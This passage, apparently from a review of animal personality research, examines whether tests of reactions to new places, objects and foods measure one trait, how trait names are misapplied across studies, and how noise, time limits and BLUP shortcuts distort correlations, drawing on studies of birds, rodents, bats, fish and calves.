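*Aggressive behavior as a predictor of home range size* reports a similar correlation in two species of Darwin's finches. The researchers hung a metal grid or a colored bag in the vegetation, blew a bird whistle, and timed how long birds took to come within 10 meters. Fifteen of the birds that came, eight medium tree finches and seven small ground finches, had already taken a novel-environment test. Their exploration scores on the two tests correlated at 0.6. The correlation was about as large within each species but not significant, because seven or eight birds are too few. There was no food by the object, so the result is evidence about interest in novelty more than fear of it. The correlation also excludes all the birds that stayed away from the object.

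### Chickadees and food-storing corvids

In mountain chickadees, by contrast, Fox and colleagues (2009) found that how much a bird explored an unfamiliar room did not correlate with how much it explored a new object (*Behavioural profile predicts dominance status in mountain chickadees*). Only the room score predicted which of two males would dominate the other, which is another reason to keep the scores separate. Kozlovsky, Branch and colleagues, in *Elevation-related differences in novel environment exploration and social dominance*, found that chickadees from high and low elevations differed in how they explored a new environment but not in neophobia. This difference between populations is only indirect evidence, because the birds that explore most within each population could still be the least neophobic, even if the two populations have the same average neophobia.

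Vernouillet and Kelly studied four food-storing species in the crow family: 12 pinyon jays, 12 Clark's nutcrackers, seven California scrub jays and seven black-billed magpies. Each bird started in a box in a room with five artificial trees. The researchers opened the box by remote control and watched the bird for 20 minutes. They repeated the test six to eight months later in a room with different curtains. They also showed the pinyon jays and nutcrackers four new objects in the first room, one a day, including a red cup and a yellow plastic duck.

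Vernouillet and Kelly found that some measures of exploration were repeatable over time in some species, although they concluded that exploration is not a personality trait in these birds because it was not repeatable across time or context. The time a bird took to reach the first tree was repeatable in three of the four species (repeatability of 0.59 to 0.90). Nutcrackers were fairly consistent in how quickly they approached new objects (0.47), but pinyon jays were not consistent at all. As Vernouillet and Kelly suggest, birds that remember thousands of hiding places may stop finding a room new after one visit, so a second trial may not measure the same thing as the first.

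The comparison between the two tests is even weaker. The researchers correlated only the measurements that were repeatable or nearly so, which left two correlations for each species, ranging from −0.27 to 0.25. Three of the four used the time a bird took to leave the starting box on the day of the object test, which is not clearly a reaction to the object. The fourth, between the number of trees a nutcracker visited and the time it took to approach an object, was −0.27. Nutcrackers that visited more trees approached the object slightly sooner, as they would if exploration were one trait, but with only 12 birds this is weak evidence either way.

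### How different are these results?

The sizes of the correlations suggest a less clear division between species than statistical significance does. By significance alone, redstarts and finches have a single response to new objects and places, while sparrows and nutcrackers do not. In the table below, a positive number means that animals that were slow or inactive in one test tended to be slow in the other. The last column gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well, calculated from each correlation and its sample size with Fisher's transformation.

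| Species | New place | New object | Correlation | Animals | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's finches (two species) | exploration score | time to approach | 0.60 | 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| Daurian redstart | movements in cage | time to return to nest | 0.54 | 43 | 0.29 to 0.72 |
| House sparrow | time to feed | time to feed | 0.33 | 26 | −0.07 to 0.64 |
| Clark's nutcracker | trees visited | time to approach | 0.27 | 12 | −0.36 to 0.73 |

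All four intervals overlap, and a true correlation of 0.4 would fit every row. The gap between the sparrows and the redstarts is about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. The sparrows' value in the table is somewhat high because it is the largest of their 12 correlations. The time the sparrows spent in the new cage was almost uncorrelated with their reactions to objects (−0.06 and 0.01).

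If the species do differ, part of the reason may be how the birds entered the new place. The redstarts had no choice, while the sparrows and nutcrackers could stay where they were. *Fear and Exploration in European Starlings* describes an experiment in which mice had higher levels of a stress hormone after being put in a new environment with no escape, but not after meeting a new object in a familiar one. This fits Carter and colleagues' conclusion that forced tests are more likely to measure fear. Dusang and colleagues cite positive correlations in jackdaws, mallards and great tits (though the link is weak in urban great tits) and null results in zebra finches and pied flycatchers. Those studies used such different methods that it is hard to separate the effect of the species from that of the test.

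### New foods

Reactions to new food are less closely related to the rest. Costa, Neave and colleagues (2020), in *Use of a food neophobia test to characterize personality traits*, tested 33 dairy calves, each alone in a pen, on four consecutive days. On the first day, the pen was empty. On the second, an unfamiliar woman stood still in the middle, and on the third, a large black bucket stood there instead. On the fourth, one of two white buckets held a feed the calves had never eaten.

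Calves that touched the woman sooner also tended to touch the black bucket sooner, and spent longer touching both. A principal component analysis grouped these measurements into one score, which Costa and colleagues called "bold". Behavior in the empty pen formed two other scores, "exploratory" and "active". None of the three predicted how long a calf took to approach and eat the new feed. Together they explained 2 percent of the variation in that time, and the bolder calves were, if anything, slightly slower.

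The calf study is weaker evidence about new places than it may appear, because the calves had already spent two two-hour sessions in the pen as a group. Only being there alone was new on the first day. The analysis also used varimax rotation, which makes the scores uncorrelated by design, so it can't show that boldness and exploration are independent in calves. Some responses to the black bucket went with boldness, but the time a calf spent looking at it went with exploration of the empty pen. Touching a new object and watching it from a distance may be different responses, as the distinction between approach and avoidance would suggest.

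Activity was the only score that predicted how calves behaved in the food test. More active calves ate less of the new feed and spent more time inspecting the buckets, including the empty one. Costa and colleagues suspect that activity reflected distress at being alone, in which case the food test partly measured that distress. They didn't offer a familiar feed for comparison, so some calves may also have eaten little because they weren't hungry.

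An experiment on chickens avoids some of these problems. In *Artificially Increased Yolk Hormone Levels and Neophobia in Domestic Chicks*, the researchers timed how long chicks took to eat new foods from a familiar trough and, on another day, familiar food from a strange green and yellow trough. The tests were so similar that the shared procedure alone might have produced some correlation, yet the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.10. Of all these studies, this one gives the clearest sign that an animal's reaction to one kind of novelty need not predict its reaction to another.

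Other evidence is mixed. Costa and colleagues cite a study of adult cows that found no consistency between reactions to new foods, objects and people, but also studies of fallow deer and house sparrows in which reactions to objects and foods were well correlated. House sparrows may therefore have a shared response to new objects and foods that doesn't extend to new places. However, Krajcir, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found in *Eurasian tree sparrows are more food neophobic and habituate to novel objects* that house sparrows tried new foods more readily than tree sparrows, although the two species didn't differ in neophobia toward new objects.

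### Which novelty tests can share a name?

The redstart tests are interchangeable, by Thorndike's standard, for at least one question. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which females throw cuckoo eggs out of their nests, and the two tests led to the same conclusion. Females that rejected the egg had returned past the ball sooner, in an average of 9.6 minutes against 16.8 for those that accepted it, and had moved more in the cage, making about 81 movements against 59. A single label for the two scores is reasonable for that question, though this could change if someone corrects the return times for each female's usual speed.

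Even in redstarts, though, one test is a poor substitute for the other when judging individual birds. If a researcher used each test to split the females into a bold half and a shy half, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that only about 68 percent of them fell in the same half both times, compared with 50 percent by chance. This assumes roughly bell-shaped scores.

In dairy calves, one label can cover touching a new object and touching an unfamiliar person, but eating a new food needs a separate label, as it does in chicks. Darwin's finches probably fit the same pattern as the redstarts, though 15 birds are too few to be sure. In house sparrows and mountain chickadees, as in the guppies, researchers should not describe a reaction to new objects as a reaction to new places. There is too little evidence to decide for the nutcrackers and pinyon jays, and the scrub jays and magpies were not given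 the object test. "Neophobia" without a qualifier is hard to defend for any of these species, because nobody has shown in any of them that the same individuals avoid new objects, new places and new foods.

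## How does the same score come to carry different trait names?

Researchers sometimes publish the same kind of measurement under different trait names. This is the reverse of using one name for tests that disagree, as happens with "neophobia" in house sparrows. A search for studies of exploration will then miss results published under "activity" or "boldness". A correlation between two such traits may also look like a discovery when both scores mostly reflect how much the animal moved.

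### Names for open-field and novel-object scores

Psychologists designed the open-field test to measure emotionality in rodents, as *Development of behavioural profile in the Northern common boa (Boa imperator)* explains, and biologists later used it to measure exploration in lizards and snakes. Carter and colleagues cite a 1976 review by Walsh and Cummins, who found that researchers had taken the test to measure emotionality, fear, exploration and, when several animals shared the arena, gregariousness. Some of these names belong to different scores, such as defecation, which Hall used to measure emotionality, but researchers have also given movement alone several names.

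Bednarz and Zwolak (2022), in *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season*, put wild yellow-necked mice in a plexiglass box, counted how often each one crossed the low partitions on the floor in two minutes, and called the count exploration. *Repeatability and consistency of individual behaviour*, a study of harvest mice, tracked how far each mouse moved in a round bucket and called the distance activity. Rasmussen and Belk (2017), in *Predation environment affects boldness temperament of neotropical livebearers*, treated movement in a forced open-field test as boldness and a lack of movement as fearfulness.

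Responses to a new object also have a range of names. Carter and colleagues list two studies that called them boldness (Frost and colleagues; Kurvers and colleagues, 2009), while Réale and colleagues classed them as exploration. Zhang and colleagues used "neophobia" for the time a redstart took to return to her nest past a ping-pong ball. *Energy Reserves, Information Need and a Pinch of Personality Determine Decision-Making*, a study of blue tits, used "neophilia" for the time a bird took to touch an object on an ordinary perch and "neophobia" for the time it took to feed beside an object.

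| Score | Name given | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in an open field | activity | *Repeatability and consistency of individual behaviour* |
| Partition crossings in an open field | exploration | Bednarz and Zwolak |
| Movement in a forced open field | boldness (lack of movement: fearfulness) | Rasmussen and Belk |
| Defecation in an open field | emotionality | Hall |
| Response to a new object | boldness | Frost and colleagues; Kurvers and colleagues |
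| Response to a new object | exploration | Réale and colleagues |
| Time to return past a new object | neophobia | Zhang and colleagues |
| Time to touch a new object away from food | neophilia | *Energy Reserves, Information Need and a Pinch of Personality Determine Decision-Making* |

Sometimes researchers choose a name by convention. Bednarz and Zwolak measured a mouse's capacity to explore just after being put in a strange box, and they concede that this could also be called boldness. They followed Réale and colleagues in calling it exploration because the box was new to the mice. They were studying how risk-taking varies with season, sex and body mass, and both words describe risky behavior, so the choice made little difference to their conclusions. But it could determine whether a reviewer who collects studies by label includes theirs.

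### When are two names a mistake?

Researchers commit a jangle fallacy only when they use two names for one trait and treat them as two traits. A list of names therefore doesn't prove a jangle fallacy, just as a list of tests called "boldness" doesn't prove a jingle fallacy. Jangle fallacies are easily confused with cases in which one apparatus yields two distinct scores or one score reflects two traits.

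The harvest mouse study took two scores from one apparatus. Besides the distance each mouse moved, the researchers recorded how many seconds it spent in the inner part of the bucket. They called this boldness, because rodents tend to stay near walls to avoid birds of prey. A mouse that kept running along the wall would be very active but not bold. The two names describe different behavior, so there is no jangle fallacy, even though both scores come from the same recording. Either name could still be wrong. The researchers left out the record of one mouse that never moved from the middle, where they had released it. It would have had the highest possible boldness score, although it may have been frozen with fear.

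In *Associations between metabolic rate and personality in a free-living small mammal*, Qiu, Schradin and colleagues (2025) took three scores from one apparatus. They put 75 wild female bush Karoo rats, one at a time, in a dark box and opened a door to an arena. A rat's boldness score was whether it came out within ten minutes, its activity score was the distance it then covered in five minutes, and its exploration score was the share of those five minutes it spent investigating the walls and corners. The three scores were correlated, which Qiu and colleagues interpreted as a behavioral syndrome, but they would also be correlated if they all measured one trait.

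The other results do little to separate activity from exploration. Rats with a higher resting metabolic rate scored higher on both, with similar slopes (0.17 and 0.23), as did rats born later in the season. Walking and sniffing at a wall are visibly different behaviors, so it is reasonable to describe them with two names, but the study gives much less reason to think that the names stand for two underlying traits.

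A single score can also reflect two traits. The distance an animal covers in a new arena depends on both how much it wants to investigate and how much it moves in general, so Carter and colleagues ask whether researchers who use distance to measure exploration should control for activity. *Extensive Behavioural Divergence following Colonisation of the Freshwater Environment in Threespine Sticklebacks* recorded the information needed to do this, measuring how long and how far each fish swam in a new environment, which it called exploration, and again once the fish knew its tank, which it called activity. If one laboratory called the distance in a new arena "exploration" and another called it "activity", each name would be partly right, but the score would not be a pure measure of either trait.

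### One cage and three traits in bats

A study of nectar-feeding bats may contain a jangle fallacy. In *Social vocalizations indicate behavioural type in Glossophagine bats*, Schabacker, Castiglione and colleagues (2025) tested 60 wild males in the same flight cage under three conditions: with nothing added, with a new object hanging from the ceiling, and with a feeder under a bright light. A principal component analysis produced two summary scores for each condition. The researchers named the main score "proactiveness" in the empty cage, "exploration" with the object and "boldness" with the lit feeder.

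All three scores relied heavily on the same measurements of movement. A loading shows how closely a measurement follows a summary score, with 1 as the maximum. The number of times a bat perched had loadings of 0.85 to 0.92 on the three scores, and the share of the cage it visited 0.83 to 0.86. The number of times it inspected the new object was the only measurement specific to the object, and its loading on "exploration" was 0.46. Feeding and approaching the feeder had higher loadings on "boldness", at 0.72 and 0.80.

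Among the 43 bats that were active in all three tests, "exploration" correlated with "boldness" at 0.67 and with "proactiveness" at 0.47. Schabacker and colleagues described these correlations as behavioral syndromes. A simpler explanation is that some bats move more than others, whatever is in the cage.

Schabacker and colleagues also ran control tests, which few researchers in this field do. The bats inspected a new object more often than a familiar one, and fed less often when the light was on. These results support using object inspections as a measure of exploration and feeding under the light as a measure of boldness, but they don't support giving those names to perching and flying, which made up much of the summary scores.

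"Proactiveness" and "boldness" correlated at only 0.24, which was not statistically significant and counts against the idea that all three names refer to a single trait. Leaving out the bats that hardly flew may have lowered this correlation, since the bats' overall movement was very consistent across the three tests (a repeatability of 0.93). "Exploration" and "boldness" are the pair of names most likely to be a jangle fallacy here.

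The bat tests also give a clear example of one score reflecting two traits. In the empty cage, the share of time a bat spent flying loaded 0.67 on "proactiveness" and 0.68 on the second summary score, which Schabacker and colleagues called "agitation". A bat could fly for a long time because it was visiting every corner or because it couldn't settle.

### Boldness and neophobia in urban great tits

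Researchers in Antwerp had more justification for using two names for almost the same measurement. In *Serotonin transporter (SERT) polymorphisms, personality and problem-solving in urban great tits*, Grunst, Grunst and colleagues (2021) scared incubating females off their nests and filmed the nest boxes for an hour to see how long each bird took to go back in. They called this time boldness in a baseline trial, when they left nothing on the box, and neophobia in a trial when they left a new object on it.

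A female returning to a box with a strange object on it has to overcome both her wariness of the object and her fright at being chased off. Grunst and colleagues recognized this, and found that females who were slow to return without the object also tended to be slow with it. Return time with the object therefore probably reflects two traits, so they adjusted it for each female's return time without the object.

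The simplest adjustment is to subtract the time a bird normally takes to feed from the time it takes with a new object beside the dish. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* used this difference and called it "pure" neophobia. A bird that normally fed after 40 seconds but took 100 seconds with the object present would score 60.

Grunst and colleagues used regression instead. They predicted each return time with the object from the baseline time, and kept the difference between the actual and predicted times, called the residual. Suppose females that return after 10 minutes without the object typically take 18 minutes with it. One that takes 25 minutes would score 7, and one that takes 12 minutes would score −6. (The researchers worked with logarithms of the times, but the principle is the same.)

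Neither method isolates neophobia perfectly. With subtraction, a female that happens to be slow in the baseline trial seems less neophobic than she is. Regression reduces this problem but can leave some boldness in the score. Let $B$ be a female's lasting boldness, expressed as extra delay, and $F$ the lasting delay caused by her fear of the object. In a simple model, with $e_1$ and $e_2$ as chance variation,

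baseline time $= B + e_1$, and time with object $= B + F + e_2$.

If $B$, $F$ and the chance variation are unrelated, the regression slope equals $R$, the repeatability of the baseline time. The residual then contains $(1 - R)B$ as well as $F$. Grunst and colleagues estimated $R$ at 0.44, so adjusting for a single baseline trial would leave 56 percent of the boldness delay in the neophobia score.

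The adjusted score had a repeatability of 0.43, slightly below the 0.47 of the unadjusted time. Females therefore differed consistently in something besides their measured baseline time, although part of that may have been boldness that the adjustment didn't remove. Better evidence for the second name comes from a separate test, in which the birds explored an unfamiliar room. Females that moved more in the room returned past the object sooner than predicted. Leftover boldness is unlikely to explain this, because baseline return time, the measure of boldness, was unrelated to how much they moved.

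However, chance could easily account for the difference between the two results. The slope was −0.016 for adjusted neophobia and −0.001 for boldness, with standard errors of 0.007 and 0.009, so the gap of 0.015 has a standard error of about 0.011. A genetic result also suggests a difference, but it is weak too. Females with two different copies of one variant in a serotonin gene returned sooner than others when the object was there, but not when it was absent. This result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the 12 variants they tested.

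"Neophobia" is therefore a reasonable but provisional name for the adjusted score. A lack of correlation between that score and the baseline time would not be further evidence for the name, because regression removes the linear relation between them. The name fits the unadjusted time less well, though Grunst and colleagues sometimes use it for that time too, and Zhang and colleagues used an unadjusted time for their redstarts. Anyone comparing "neophobia" in the two species should first check that both scores are adjusted in the same way.

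### Forced and free entry to an open field

In the open-field test, one fallacy can easily replace the other, as Carter and colleagues warn. One laboratory might let animals enter an arena when they choose while another puts them in by hand, and both might call the distance traveled "exploration". If the animals in the second laboratory run because they are anxious, the shared name is a jingle fallacy. Renaming the second score "anxiety" would fix that, but if the same animals would rank alike in both versions, the new name creates a jangle fallacy. Researchers can't tell which mistake they are making until they test the same animals both ways.

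Even if "anxiety" is the right word for the forced version, it isn't obvious which animals are anxious. Rasmussen and Belk took a lack of movement as a sign of fear. Schabacker and colleagues thought bats might fly around more under stress because they were looking for a way out. Some of Bednarz and Zwolak's mice froze for the whole test, while others were highly active throughout.

Two studies of small livebearing fish reached conflicting conclusions about fish that live with predators. *Size doesn't matter, sex does* reports that when fish could leave a shelter in their own time, a species from waters with many predators came out sooner than a closely related species from waters without them. It concludes that the fish living with predators were bolder. Rasmussen and Belk used a forced test and found that fish from sites with predators were more fearful. The conflict may be due to the difference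 in species or to the way the fish entered the test. A reviewer who pooled the two as studies of boldness could wrongly conclude that predators have no consistent effect on it.

Some tests are partly forced and partly free. Qiu and colleagues let their rats choose whether to enter the arena, then shut the door behind them. Because the rats could not leave, they may still have covered some of the distance while searching for an exit.

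### How a control trial changed a label

Carter and colleagues describe a stickleback experiment in which Dingemanse and colleagues (2007) replaced "boldness" with "exploration-avoidance of an altered environment" because the fish behaved the same, on average, whether the next compartment held a predator or was empty. The empty-compartment trial helped them avoid a jangle fallacy. Without it, they would have published the behavior as boldness, while another laboratory that watched sticklebacks in a rearranged tank could have published the same behavior as exploration.

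The new name fits what the researchers did, but an unchanged average doesn't prove that the predator had no effect. Some fish may have become more cautious beside it and others more active, and the changes canceled out. To show that both trials measured the same trait, researchers would also have to find that individual fish ranked alike in the two. The fish may also have sensed little danger from a predator in another compartment. In the later stickleback study that separated activity from exploration, the researchers simulated an attack during feeding, using a replica of a heron's head or a lure shaped like a predatory fish. They called the response boldness, a name with a clearer connection to risk.

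Control trials also affected how researchers interpreted the behavior of great-tailed grackles in *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors*. Many of the birds failed to come to a table with a new object on it, which looks like neophobia. But they often stayed away when there was no new object too, and the researchers suggested that the birds may have lacked motivation. They still used the difference between each grackle's landing times with and without the object as its neophobia score, and ranked some birds as more neophobic than others. Since the objects caused no detectable delay on average, those rankings could mostly reflect how motivated each bird was on the day.

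## When two tests fail to correlate, is the shared label wrong?

Two tests that share a label can fail to correlate because they measure different things, but also because the scores are noisy, too few animals took part, or a time limit hid differences between the animals. So a missing correlation isn't enough to show a jingle fallacy. Even when the true correlation is zero, researchers can disagree about what that implies for the label.

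### Four readings of a correlation

In their review, Carter and colleagues describe four ways to interpret a comparison between two tests. The interpretation depends on whether the researcher is checking the tests or looking for links between traits.

| Result | If the researcher is checking tests | If the researcher is looking for links |
|---|---|---|
| The scores correlate | both tests measure one trait | a behavioral syndrome links two traits |
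| The scores don't correlate | the tests measure different traits | no syndrome links the two traits |

Suppose the fish that leave a shelter quickly also swim up to a predator. A researcher who called both behaviors "boldness" from the start will say that the tests agree. Another who called leaving the shelter "exploration" will report a syndrome linking exploration and boldness. They have the same data, but each assumed how many traits there are when naming the behaviors.

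Carter and colleagues suggest checking discriminant validity by adding a test of something else, such as aggression. If reactions to a new object correlate with aggression but not with reactions to a new arena, they say, a researcher could conclude that the object and aggression tests measure the same trait, for example boldness.

That conclusion is premature. *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality* describes a link between aggressiveness and boldness as the most widely documented behavioral syndrome, and biologists who study it treat the two as separate traits. They would expect the pattern in the example if the object test measured boldness, the aggression test measured aggressiveness, and a syndrome linked the two traits.

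Two tests that correlate only at some ages may measure different traits, since good tests of one trait should agree at each age tested. Smith and Blumstein (2012) describe a study of fishing spiders by Johnson and Sih (2007) in which boldness was correlated across contexts in adults but not in juveniles. However, the juveniles may have behaved less consistently, which would weaken the correlation even if the tests measured a single trait.

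### Could the trait depend on context?

When researchers expect two tests to correlate and find no correlation, they usually conclude that the trait is context-specific and that both tests are correctly named. Coleman and Wilson drew this conclusion about sunfish.

This may well be true of some animals. But two tests also fail to correlate when one of them is mislabeled. If researchers attribute every missing correlation to context, no comparison can ever show that a test measures something other than boldness.

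One way to tell the two explanations apart is to run a second test in the same context. If sunfish have a lasting level of boldness toward threats, those that tolerate an approaching meterstick should also tolerate another threat, such as a model heron. If the meterstick score doesn't correlate with any other test of response to threats, it probably reflects something peculiar to metersticks.

Researchers can also change the risk, as in the stickleback experiment with and without a predator. If both tests measure willingness to take risks, the animals should become more cautious in both when the danger increases.

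A more demanding method is to measure one response at several levels of risk and fit a line for each animal. Behavioral ecologists call this line a behavioral reaction norm. If the animals' rank order shifts gradually as the risk grows, context is changing a single kind of behavior. Carter and colleagues note that this method requires measuring the same response in every situation. It would work for the time a fish takes to leave a shelter with predators at different distances, but not for comparing a baboon's alarm at a snake with the time it spends handling an egg.

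Repeating the original comparison is less informative. Smith and Blumstein also cite Sinn and colleagues (2008), who found that dumpling squid could be bold in one context and shy in another throughout their development. A result that recurs at several ages is unlikely to be due to chance, but a mislabeled test would also give the same result at every age.

### How noise weakens a correlation

All of this assumes that the two tests really are uncorrelated. Noise can make a strong correlation look weak, and the size of this effect is easy to calculate.

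Each score combines an animal's lasting tendency with whatever affected it that day, such as hunger or a slammed door. If the chance effects in one test are unrelated to those in the other, they add to the spread of the scores without making the two scores rise and fall together. A correlation measures how far scores vary together relative to their spread, so it shrinks:

$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$

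Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the repeatabilities of the two tests. Suppose the lasting tendencies correlate at 0.8, so the tests measure nearly the same thing, and each test has a repeatability of 0.4, which is fairly typical of animal behavior. The expected correlation between the scores is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The scores would share about 10 percent of their variation, even though the lasting tendencies share 64 percent.

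Sampling error adds to the problem. With 57 animals, as in the baboon study, an observed correlation of 0.32 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.54. If the true correlation were 0.32, about one in three studies of this size would produce no significant correlation.

Testing each animal several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. The repeatability of an average of $k$ trials is

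$R_k = kR / (1 + (k - 1)R)$.

Averaging three trials per test raises repeatability from 0.4 to 0.67 and the expected correlation between the tests from 0.32 to 0.53. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the link, a researcher would need about 75 animals with one trial per test, or 26 with three. The total number of trials is almost the same, but a researcher can find out how noisy the tests are only by repeating them.

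Repeatability also depends on how long researchers wait between trials. *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* reports that, in wild male collared flycatchers, scores for novelty avoidance, risk-taking and aggression tended to be considerably more repeatable within a year than between years. Repeatability estimated from trials a week apart would therefore be too high for a comparison spread over several years. The observed correlation between novelty avoidance and aggression also changed sign from year to year, apparently because competition for breeding opportunities and the mix of ages changed, so a study in any one year might have found a positive link, a negative link or none.

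### How short-term changes can hide a shared trait

The formula above fails when the chance effects in the two tests are related. A fish might take an emergence test and, an hour later, a novel-object test. On days when it happens to leave the shelter early, it spends longer in the open, gets a fright and hangs back from the object. Over the season, bold fish still act more boldly than shy fish in both tests, but on days when a fish is bolder than usual in one test, it tends to be shyer than usual in the other.

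The observed correlation combines the two patterns:

$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{among}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2} + r_{\text{within}} \sqrt{(1 - R_1)(1 - R_2)}$

The among-individual correlation, $r_{\text{among}}$, is the link between the animals' lasting tendencies. The within-individual correlation, $r_{\text{within}}$, is the link between the same animal's short-term ups and downs on the two tests. If $r_{\text{among}}$ is 0.8, $r_{\text{within}}$ is −0.5 and both repeatabilities are 0.4, then

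$r_{\text{observed}} = 0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.02$.

The tests measure almost the same lasting trait, but the scores look unrelated. Testing more animals wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.02 correlation.

Short-term changes can also create a correlation where there is no shared trait. If hunger makes a fish quicker in both tests, so that $r_{\text{within}}$ is 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.30 even if $r_{\text{among}}$ is zero. *Defining behavioural syndromes and the role of 'syndrome deviation'* (Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Nakagawa, 2012) argues that only the among-individual correlation is evidence of a behavioral syndrome. The same reasoning applies to a trait label, which is supposed to describe lasting differences between individuals.

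This kind of masking may not be typical. Brommer and Class (2017), in *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes*, collected 109 pairs of observed and among-individual correlations from 30 studies of 22 species. On average, the observed correlations predicted the among-individual correlations reasonably well in both size and direction, although Brommer and Class had expected them to be a poor guide.

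This makes strong masking unlikely in a typical study. When both repeatabilities are 0.4, the formula allows the observed correlation to equal the among-individual correlation only if the within-individual correlation has the same value. Short-term changes within individuals must therefore usually link the two behaviours in the same direction as lasting differences between individuals. But Brommer and Class warn that similarity on average doesn't justify substituting the observed correlation for the among-individual one in any particular study, and a dispute over a label usually concerns a particular study.

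Researchers can't separate the two correlations with only one trial per animal. They need repeated trials of both tests and a multivariate mixed model, which analyzes the two behaviors together. The model splits the variation in each behavior into lasting and short-term parts, then estimates the correlation between the behaviors for each part, with a margin of error.

### Why predicted scores mislead

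As a shortcut, many researchers fit a separate model to each test, predict a lasting score for every animal, and then correlate the two sets of predictions. These predictions, called best linear unbiased predictions (BLUPs), are estimates, often based on two or three trials, but the correlation treats them as exact measurements.

*Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology* (Houslay and Wilson, 2017) gives a worked example with two personality traits. Correlating the predictions (BLUPs) for each trait gave a P value of 0.0019, which most researchers would regard as strong evidence of a link. A model that analyzed both traits together gave 0.12, and its confidence interval included zero. The data for the accompanying tutorial, published as *Haggis data*, are simulated measurements of boldness and exploration, so they illustrate the error but don't show how often it changes a published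 conclusion. Houslay and Wilson accept that many individual findings may hold up.

The predictions are still useful for picking out the boldest animals in a group, but they become a problem when researchers use them to test a relationship across the population. Hadfield, Wilson and colleagues had already shown in *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution* that such tests can give biased estimates and too much confidence.

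Houslay and Wilson list the baboon study and Beckmann and Biro's damselfish study among their examples of the shortcut. The main danger of the shortcut is finding correlations that aren't there, but both studies reported no correlation, so neither result is a false positive. However, the shortcut also makes confidence intervals too narrow, so a correlation near zero will seem to be stronger evidence against a link than it is.

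The shortcut also doesn't remove the effects of noise. If every animal has the same number of trials, each animal's predicted score is its average score moved toward the group's average by the same proportion. The correlation between predictions therefore equals the correlation between averages, which noise still weakens and short-term changes can still mask.

Houslay and Wilson warn that principal component analysis of observed scores produces components that mix lasting differences among individuals with short-term changes. They recommend estimating the among-individual correlations first, then looking for components in those.

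The better models need a lot of data and may fail to give a usable answer with small samples. Houslay and Wilson say such a failure usually means the study is too small to answer the question, and isn't a reason to go back to correlating predictions. When more trials are impossible, they consider it acceptable to report the ordinary correlation and state its assumptions.

### Time limits and strong situations

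Time limits also weaken correlations, because animals that reach the limit all get the same score even if their underlying tendencies differ. If those tendencies have a roughly bell-shaped distribution and half the animals reach the limit in one test, that test's correlation with another falls by about 14 percent. If 80 percent reach the limit, it falls by about 35 percent. A time limit in one test is therefore unlikely to hide a strong correlation by itself, but it can when combined with noise and a small sample.

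High repeatability doesn't rule out this problem, because a fish that never leaves its shelter gets the maximum score in every trial and looks perfectly consistent.

In the baboon study, the crowding seems to have been among the shy animals. Carter and colleagues gave any baboon that never approached the food the maximum time of 150 seconds, and their main boldness score bunched more animals toward the shy end. Few baboons are likely to have handled the food long enough to reach the 150-second cut-off. In most of the food tests, they inspected the food only briefly and didn't eat it, and in 2010 they inspected it for 20 seconds on average and 120 at most. The food test therefore separated bold baboons from one another better than it separated shy ones.

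When a stimulus is so frightening that nearly every animal reacts alike, individuals vary less. Psychologists call this a strong situation. Suppose a mild threat produces a variance of 4 among individuals and 6 within them, for a repeatability of 0.4. If a more frightening threat cuts the variance among individuals to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, repeatability drops to 0.14. The expected correlation with another test then falls from 0.32 to 0.19, although the animals' lasting tendencies are as closely related as before.

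### Which missing correlations hold up?

After these checks, the baboon result is still evidence against a strong shared trait. Single tests had low repeatabilities (0.26 and 0.34), but the baboons took an average of about 2.8 food tests and 2.7 snake tests each, and Carter and colleagues describe combining scores across years. Averaging that many trials would raise the repeatabilities to about 0.50 and 0.58. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as about 0.43, which a study of 57 baboons would detect more than 90% of the time. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.27, which the study would miss almost half the time.

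Short-term changes are unlikely to have masked a correlation, because the baboons met the snake and the food on separate occasions. A good or bad year could have affected both scores, though. The researchers also used different foods each year, which may partly explain why the food scores were not more repeatable. The two tests probably don't measure the same trait, but the baboons' reactions to snakes and new foods may still be moderately related.

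The chick result also looks fairly secure. The correlations between eating new food and eating beside a strange trough were at most 0.10. Noise alone could reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.10 only if the two tests' repeatabilities averaged about 0.13, which would make the tests nearly useless. The chicks took the two tests on different days, so short-term changes are unlikely to have masked a link.

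The sunfish result is harder to quantify, but noise is not the obvious explanation, because individual fish were consistent in each test. In other comparisons, Coleman and Wilson also found a peak among intermediate fish, which noise would tend to flatten rather than create. A single level of boldness probably didn't govern both of the sunfish's reactions. Nobody gave the fish a second test of each kind, so it is still unclear whether boldness is context-specific or one test had the wrong name.

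The house sparrow result doesn't show whether the shared label is wrong. The highest correlation between feeding in a new cage and feeding beside a new object was 0.33. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two repeatabilities, 0.67 and 0.62, gives an estimated true correlation of 0.51. If the researchers averaged each bird's trials before correlating them, the estimate is about 0.40. Correcting the upper end of the confidence interval in the same way gives a value between 0.78 and 0.99, so these data are compatible with two tests of nearly the same trait, but also with no relationship.

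Each damselfish took the emergence test only once, so nobody can say how much noise matters. A true correlation of 0.8 with a perfectly measured home score would appear as 0.51 if the emergence test had a repeatability of 0.4, and as 0.25 if its repeatability were 0.1. The calves also met each stimulus only once, and the nutcracker study had only 12 birds.

The guppy result is no more conclusive, because Burns found the novel-object scores unstable and many trials ended before the fish came near the object. A longer trial with an object that more fish approach might produce a different result.

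## How can researchers check what a test measures?

A single correlation between two tests is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low. Psychologists therefore measure several traits, each in several ways, and compare all the correlations. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out the rules for doing this, and biologists have begun to adapt them to animals.

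### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

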